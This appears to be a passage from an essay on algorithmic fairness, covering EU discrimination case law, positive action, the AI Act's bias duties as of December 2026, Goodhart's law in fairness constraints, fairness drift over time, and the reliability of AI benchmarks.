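The context of a gap can matter as much as its size. In a case about cuts to large pensions, which may have affected more men than women, the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, saw little reason for concern. Men had more of these pensions because they earned more and held more management posts, so the cuts did not worsen an existing inequality. Under demographic parity, a ten-point gap counts the same whichever group is behind.

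Closing the gap completely does not guarantee compliance with EU law either. In Cresco, a case about religious holidays, the Court ruled that an employer could not restore equality by taking a benefit away from the favoured workers, but had to extend it to the others. In Milkova, it limited this principle to cases where there is "a valid point of reference" and to the period before measures restoring equal treatment are in place. Some fairness algorithms take benefits away from the favoured group, the approach the Court rejected in Cresco. The relabelled decision tree, for example, closed its gap at one man's expense, yet it would pass a test that required a gap of zero.

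Weerts and colleagues therefore argue that legal compliance cannot be reduced to one measure or threshold. A developer has to explain why a distribution of benefits and burdens is right in its context. Measurements are still useful as evidence, both for a claimant who wants to raise a presumption of discrimination and for a defendant who has to rebut it.

### Does correcting a model count as positive action?

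An employer who corrects a gap between groups may face a discrimination complaint from someone in the other group. Positive action means measures that favour a disadvantaged group, from targeted job advertisements to quotas. EU law generally allows it but doesn't require it, and the Court reviews quotas strictly. In Kalanke, the Court rejected a policy that gave women "absolute and unconditional priority" over equally qualified men. In Marschall, it accepted a preference for equally qualified women because the employer would still consider reasons specific to an individual man. In Abrahamsson, it rejected a policy that allowed a university to hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

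Müller (2023) argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning as 'Algorithmic Positive Action'* that these rules may also limit fairness interventions. If a developer adjusts a model to satisfy demographic parity, a man and a woman who would have received the same score from the original model may receive different scores because of their sex. Müller calls this possible "algorithmic reverse discrimination" and thinks group fairness measures closely resemble quotas. Demographic parity is especially vulnerable because it ignores qualifications.

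On this reading, a person might have to make the final decision on whether to apply a correction. Müller considers this a great challenge for "fairness by design", and it would be just as difficult for Pechenizkiy's "trustworthy by design". In Badeck, however, the Court allowed employers to reserve a fixed number of traineeships and job interviews for women. According to Müller, the Court made this exception because traineeships and interviews only open the way to the labour market. The exception might cover a system that selects CVs for interview.

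The five researchers who wrote the 2023 paper replied in *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024). They concede that when base rates differ, a model that satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds must treat people with similar risk profiles differently, which amounts to a hidden quota. If courts regard such methods as positive action, they will allow few of them. They might allow a tie-breaker, which treats candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by, say, no more than 0.05 and then prefers the underrepresented group. It would still need an exception for individual circumstances.

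They object to the assumption that the uncorrected system was neutral. If recruiters underrated women, the hiring records already favour men, and correcting for this prevents discrimination. If a model is less accurate for a minority, a developer may be able to improve it for that group without making it worse for anyone else. Even accurate predictions don't determine which decision is neutral. Austria's employment service used predictions of job prospects to give less support to the people with the worst prospects, while Sweden uses similar predictions to give such people more.

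A ruling on the dating app Breeze is the best support for this position. The app's developers asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it would be preferential treatment to adjust the algorithm so that dark-skinned and non-Dutch users were recommended as often as others. The Institute answered that it would not, and that Breeze was obliged to take measures. But this is the opinion of a national body, and the Court of Justice could disagree.

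The reply works best when someone can show what was wrong with the data or the model. It is weaker for demographic parity, as Weerts and colleagues acknowledge. An algorithm that equalises selection rates has no information about which women the recruiters underrated, so it may promote the wrong ones. If part of the gap reflects real differences in qualifications, the algorithm may overcorrect and become positive action. Kamiran and colleagues' "massaging" method assumes that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases. An employer with evidence for this, such as a study of how its recruiters judge CVs, could defend the method as a correction of measurement bias, but without such evidence the method looks much more like a quota.

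Weerts and colleagues also want to replace the duty not to discriminate with a positive duty to prevent discrimination. Developers would have to justify what their model predicts, deal with differences in its performance between groups, and justify how an organisation acts on the predictions. They hoped the EU's AI Act, which legislators were then completing, could begin to establish such a duty.

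### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act contains part of such a duty for high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and welfare. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to meet quality criteria. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must also have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

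As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update, and it concerns quality management. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since August 2026, and the equality directives and the GDPR apply regardless.

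A recruitment system that a provider launches before the new date can also stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Concept drift doesn't change a system's design, so drift alone would not bring an old system under the requirements.

The rules on sensitive data, by contrast, already apply. Pechenizkiy pointed out in 2021 that engineers need such data to remove bias, and the European Union has now widened the permission to use them. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It does not require this wider group to look for bias. Sex and age are not special categories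 under the GDPR, so an employer needs this permission to check a CV model for bias by ethnic origin but not for bias against women.

The processing must be "strictly necessary", a limit that the EU's data protection bodies had asked legislators to keep, according to the National Law Review. It is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, restrict who can see them, and record why it needed them.

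Two further conditions fit poorly with Pechenizkiy's agenda. No other party may receive or access the data, so an outside auditor may find it difficult to repeat the organisation's bias check. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If drift later reopens the gap between two ethnic groups, the organisation may have to collect the data again before it can detect the change.

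## Fairness measures and benchmarks that fail once they become targets

The relabelled decision tree closed its gap between men and women, but one man lost a correct prediction and no woman gained an offer. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022, since revised) explain why such results are likely when an algorithm has to satisfy a fairness measure. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A fairness constraint turns a measure into a target, so anyone who uses one has to assume an exception to the law. Weerts and colleagues think fairness measures are poor candidates for an exception because the measures reduce complicated ideas about equality to an equation between rates.

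### What a fairness measure stands in for

Whether a gap between groups is unfair depends partly on where it arose. In 2021 Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi divided the path from a person's innate potential to a prediction into four stages. Weerts and colleagues add a fifth, the effect of the prediction on the person. Bias can enter at every step, as with a job applicant:

| Step | Bias | Example |
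|---|---|---|
| From innate potential to actual traits | Life's bias | A talented child goes to a bad school and learns less |
| From actual traits to recorded data | Measurement bias | Managers give women lower appraisal scores than equally able men |
| From recorded data to prediction | Technical bias | The model is less accurate for one group |
| From prediction to effect on the person | Unequal utility | An interview is worth more to someone without a job |

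The data alone don't show which of these biases produced a gap, and people disagree about which ones a decision-maker must correct. Almost everyone objects to measurement bias, because it treats equally able people differently. Life's bias is more contentious. A luck egalitarian, for example, accepts inequalities that result from informed choices but not those from bad luck, such as being born into a poor family.

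Demographic parity is a reasonable measure if the groups have equal potential, their traits differ because of unjust circumstances, and a positive prediction benefits everyone who gets one. It is also reasonable if the groups are equally qualified and only the records make them look different. Equalized odds is suitable if the records are reliable but the model works less well for one group.

Even with good records, equalized odds can differ from the kind of equal treatment people care about. Suppose a model is equally accurate for two groups, but all its errors are false positives in one group and false negatives in the other. The model violates equalized odds, but if both kinds of error do the same harm, neither group is worse off than the other.

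### The disease example

The fifth stage matters most when a positive prediction helps some people and harms others. In the paper's main example, a model predicts who will get a deadly disease, and those with a positive prediction receive a preventive treatment with severe side effects. Everyone has the same innate risk, but more members of group A fall ill because many of them live where affordable, nutritious food is hard to find, and past injustice has left them without the means to move. This is unjust life's bias, and without the fifth stage, demographic parity would seem clearly appropriate.

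The paper gives no numbers, so the following ones are only illustrative. Of 100 people in each group, 20 in A and 10 in B will fall ill. A perfect model would make 20 positive predictions in A and 10 in B, which violates demographic parity. Forcing 15 in each group leaves at least 5 people in A untreated and gives at least 5 people in B a needless, harmful treatment. Other equal numbers don't avoid the problem:

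| Positive predictions in each group | Ill people in A who go untreated | Healthy people in B who get the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 10 | 0 or more |
| 15 | at least 5 | at least 5 |
| 20 | 0 or more | at least 10 |

The minimum number of errors is ten in every row, so maximising accuracy under this constraint does not favour any row, even though ten untreated cases of a deadly disease are presumably much worse than ten needless treatments. With 10 or 15 positive predictions, the people who go untreated belong to the group that the constraint was supposed to protect.

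This is a strong argument against demographic parity in medicine, but it isn't really an example of Goodhart's law. Equal treatment rates were a bad measure of fairness here before anyone made them a target. A perfect model would satisfy equalized odds, so someone could reply that the designer chose the wrong measure. To support its title, the paper needs a case where enforcing a sensible measure still goes wrong.

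### Separate thresholds and a lottery

Weerts and colleagues find such cases in a method that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro published in 2016. A model usually gives each person a score, and a threshold separates positive from negative predictions. The method keeps the trained model unchanged but can set a different threshold for each group, using the combination that meets the fairness constraint with the least loss of predictive performance.

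A threshold contains a moral judgement. If the scores are accurate probabilities and c is the cost of each outcome, the best threshold is

t* = [c(FP) − c(TN)] / [c(FP) − c(TN) + c(FN) − c(TP)]

where FP and FN are false positives and negatives, and TP and TN are true ones. Suppose correct predictions cost nothing and missing an illness is nine times as bad as a needless treatment. The best threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), a risk of 10%. If missing an illness is only three times as bad, it is 25%. So a clinic that treats women from a risk of 10% and men from 25% acts as if a missed illness matters three times as much in a woman. There may be a good reason for this, but the method picks the thresholds without asking anyone for one.

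Separate thresholds are not always enough to meet equalized odds, because changing a threshold can't make a model better at telling who will fall ill from who won't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men will fall ill, but the available health indicators are less informative for men. With 8 false alarms in each group, the model identifies 18 of the 20 women who will fall ill but only 14 of the 20 men. Equalized odds is a sensible measure here, and it correctly shows that the model serves men worse.

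The method can close the gap by making the model worse for women. It sets two thresholds for their scores. Twelve women, all ill, score above the upper threshold, and the clinic treats them all. The other 8 ill women and 32 healthy ones score between the two thresholds, and the clinic treats a random quarter of these 40. On average, it now treats 14 ill women and 8 healthy ones, the same as with the men. Four more women go untreated, with no benefit to the men.

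Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The objection is weaker when places are scarce, because an interview that one applicant loses goes to someone else, perhaps from the disadvantaged group. It applies fully in medicine if there is enough treatment for everyone.

Under the lottery, two women with identical records may get different decisions, and nobody can tell either of them why. Hardt and his co-authors limit it to people with uncertain scores, but a model's scores may be unreliable, particularly for small groups. The method also sets no limit on how many people the lottery may cover, and in the example it decides the treatment of 40 women out of 100.

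Enforcing a measure can also harm the disadvantaged group. In another version of the disease case, the illness is equally common in both groups but often has no symptoms in group A, so doctors and models miss it there. Say each group has 100 people, 20 of them ill, and the model finds all 20 in B but only 10 in A. Demographic parity seems appropriate because the true rates are equal. To reach it without withholding treatment from B, the clinic must treat ten more people in A, with no evidence to guide the choice. Of the 90 who remain in A, 10 are ill, so on average about one of the ten will benefit and nine will suffer side effects without benefiting. Weerts and colleagues assume that the model already selects everyone for whom treatment is worthwhile on the evidence, so the extra treatments do more harm than good.

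They do find a case in which separate thresholds work. If biased managers lower the appraisal scores of everyone in a group by about the same amount, lowering the group's threshold by that amount undoes the bias. But an employer who knows the size of the bias can correct for it without a fairness constraint, and if the groups are equally qualified, equal selection rates will follow. So even in this case, the best candidate for an exception to Goodhart's law, the employer doesn't need to make equal selection rates a target.

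### Is fairness the right question?

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that fairness is too narrow a stand-in for justice. His main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would be just even if the rates were equal, since a state that detains people for crimes they haven't committed may wrong all of them.

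He makes a similar point about software that screens job applicants. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows they have never let independent auditors test whether the products can predict job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video, one tool gave the candidate a much higher score. Checking for demographic parity and equalized odds may not reveal that a product is useless, since a program that selected applicants at random would satisfy both.

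Narayanan wants researchers to study the whole system that makes a decision, including the officials who use the scores and the procedures for appeal. In his example, a model flags two students as likely to drop out, one because of poor results and the other because they want to start a company. Only the first has much use for academic counseling. The student counselor in Eindhoven had run into nearly the same problem with strong students who left.

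Weerts and colleagues already concede much of this. They write that changing a single decision point often can't address the root causes of inequality, and that optimisation is often not the most effective way to make outcomes fairer. They recommend measuring more thoughtfully and giving the people affected a real role. They also doubt that machine learning practitioners have the moral authority to decide what a just distribution is, and call for openness about the reasons for design choices.

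Narayanan holds that fairness measures can at best alert people to a problem and should never serve as constraints, while Weerts and colleagues allow constraints if someone has defended the assumptions behind them. Their framework compares groups, so it is little help in judging a system that wrongs everybody equally. The fifth stage helps somewhat, because it requires a designer to consider how a prediction affects a person. But if COMPAS had no racial gap, only Narayanan's question would lead anyone to object to it. Pechenizkiy's refusal to build software that predicts sexual orientation from faces, whatever its error rates, is closer to Narayanan's position than to the framework he co-wrote.

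### Passing a check once and failing it later

Even a well-chosen measure, checked with good data, can become outdated. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with an income above 30,000 euros, and 60 of every 100 applicants in each of two groups qualify. A factory that employs mostly members of one group then closes, and 15 of every 100 applicants from that group drop below the threshold. The bank now approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, even though nobody has changed the model.

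Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, simulated a similar case with 2,000 artificial loan applicants. At first, income alone determined who should get a loan, and it was unrelated to age. They then made older applicants poorer on average and changed the rule for who should get a loan so that being older also counted against an applicant.

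| Model | Data | Accuracy | Approved, 40 and over | Approved, under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before the change | 100% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Original | After the change | 91.5% | 36.1% | 72.3% |
| Retrained for accuracy | After the change | 100% | 25.3% | 78.6% |
| Refitted for equal approval rates | After the change | 71.8% | 45.4% | 43.7% |

The simulation was designed to produce the fall in the second row. Retraining, the standard response to drift, restored the accuracy in the third row but widened the gap. The retrained model makes no errors and so meets equalized odds exactly, which means the same update made the model less fair by one measure and perfectly fair by another.

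The best real-world evidence comes from American veterans' hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on operations performed in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tracked the models' performance until 2023. The data, including the training year, cover 1,739,666 operations. The models were initially 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, and this gap grew in all three unchanged models. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients.

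Updating the models returned the accuracy gap between the sexes almost to its original size for readmission, reduced the gap's growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. It also didn't close the new gap between Black and white pneumonia patients. Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. Because several gaps existed at the outset, it is better evidence that fairness changes over time than that models pass a fairness check and later fail it.

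Leaving a model without updates can narrow the gap between groups by making predictions worse for one of them. In the unchanged pneumonia model, predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, so the gap narrowed. Updating the model helped the men but widened the gap again, so a hospital that monitored only the gap would have preferred the unchanged model.

Pechenizkiy's older work provides part of the basis for such monitoring. His 2014 survey of concept drift, written with Gama and colleagues, organised the methods for updating models while they are in use. Davis and colleagues used ADWIN, a well-known drift detector that Albert Bifet, who also co-wrote the survey, had published with Ricard Gavaldà in 2007. ADWIN compares recent data with older data, keeping a longer history while the data are stable and dropping old data when it detects a change. Davis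 and colleagues applied it to the reliability of predictions for all patients together, as is usual. Since about nine in ten patients were men, it could easily miss a problem that affected only women.

One remedy is to monitor each group separately, but small groups supply less data and outcomes often arrive late. Gomes, Heyden and Bahri (2024), in *Navigating Complex Machine Learning Challenges in Streaming Data*, suggest monitoring the inputs when outcomes are missing. That would show that the bank's applicants had become poorer, but not a change in who repays at a given income. They also describe how accuracy has misled drift researchers, who commonly attach a detector to a model and conclude that the detector works if accuracy rises. But a detector that resets the model at random can also raise accuracy, without detecting any drift.

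The link between drift and fairness is easier to make from Pechenizkiy's papers than from his summaries. In the abstract of his Lugano talk, *Foundations of Trustworthy AI for the Real World*, Pechenizkiy (2023) says he will discuss frugal, explainable and adversarial AI "over evolving data". He adds that some aspects of trustworthiness matter more for mostly autonomous systems, and others when people take part in the decision. He does not list fairness among the aspects.

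### From fairness measures to benchmarks

By 2026 he was applying Goodhart's law to AI evaluation in general. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks on which developers compete for the top ranking. In May 2026 he was due to speak on "When Benchmarks Mislead" at an online workshop, according to the programme published by ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers. In the abstract of his keynote for the FedCSIS conference, *Advancing the Science of Safe and Trustworthy AI Evaluation*, Pechenizkiy (2026) argues that systems optimised for benchmarks may still fail unexpectedly or behave unsafely in use.

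He gives several reasons besides Goodhart's law why benchmarks fail. A benchmark may not measure the ability it is named after (poor construct validity), or its results may not carry over to other settings (poor external validity). The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* provides good evidence of the first problem. It reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that about half test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", often without a clear definition. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

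Pechenizkiy wants to keep benchmarks but add other kinds of evidence. He lists stress tests, tests on data unlike the training data, adversarial and interactive tests, analysis of uncertainty, monitoring throughout a system's life, and evaluation centred on the people who use it. He aims to distinguish "performed competence from genuinely reliable behavior".

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of that distinction. The benchmark has 544 questions in families of four close variants. Most people find them easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Of the 18 models tested, the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and each solved every family at least once. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5%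 to 92.4%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower score is useful because it shows what a 3% error rate means for someone who needs the system to work every time, but it may not reveal a weakness that the higher score missed. The rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong.

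The results support Pechenizkiy's claim that competence and reliability differ, but they don't show that optimising for benchmarks caused the difference. If it had, models should do better on a benchmark's original wording than on new versions of the same questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested this with 21 models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the typical model scored 93.8%, but under at least one rewording, 18% of its correct answers became wrong and 64% of its wrong answers became right. Across the benchmarks, models did not consistently do better on the original wording. This looks more like unreliability than training to the test, though developers could have trained on many versions of the same problems.

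A reliability score can also become a target. Kelly and colleagues report a "reliability gap", the share of question families that a model solves at least once minus the share it solves consistently. A model that solved nothing would have a gap of zero, just as levelling down satisfies equalized odds. The share solved consistently is a safer target. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder to train on the rest.

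Their exam covers only a small part of Pechenizkiy's list. It consists of single questions and answers, so it can't show how a system behaves over a long task or after a year in use. The keynote abstract doesn't explain how to test those things either. It contains no data, procedure or definition of reliable behaviour, and it doesn't rank the proposed tests, specify who should run them or set a threshold. Consistent success on 92% of easy questions may be enough for a homework helper, but it would be alarming in a system that decides who receives childcare benefits.
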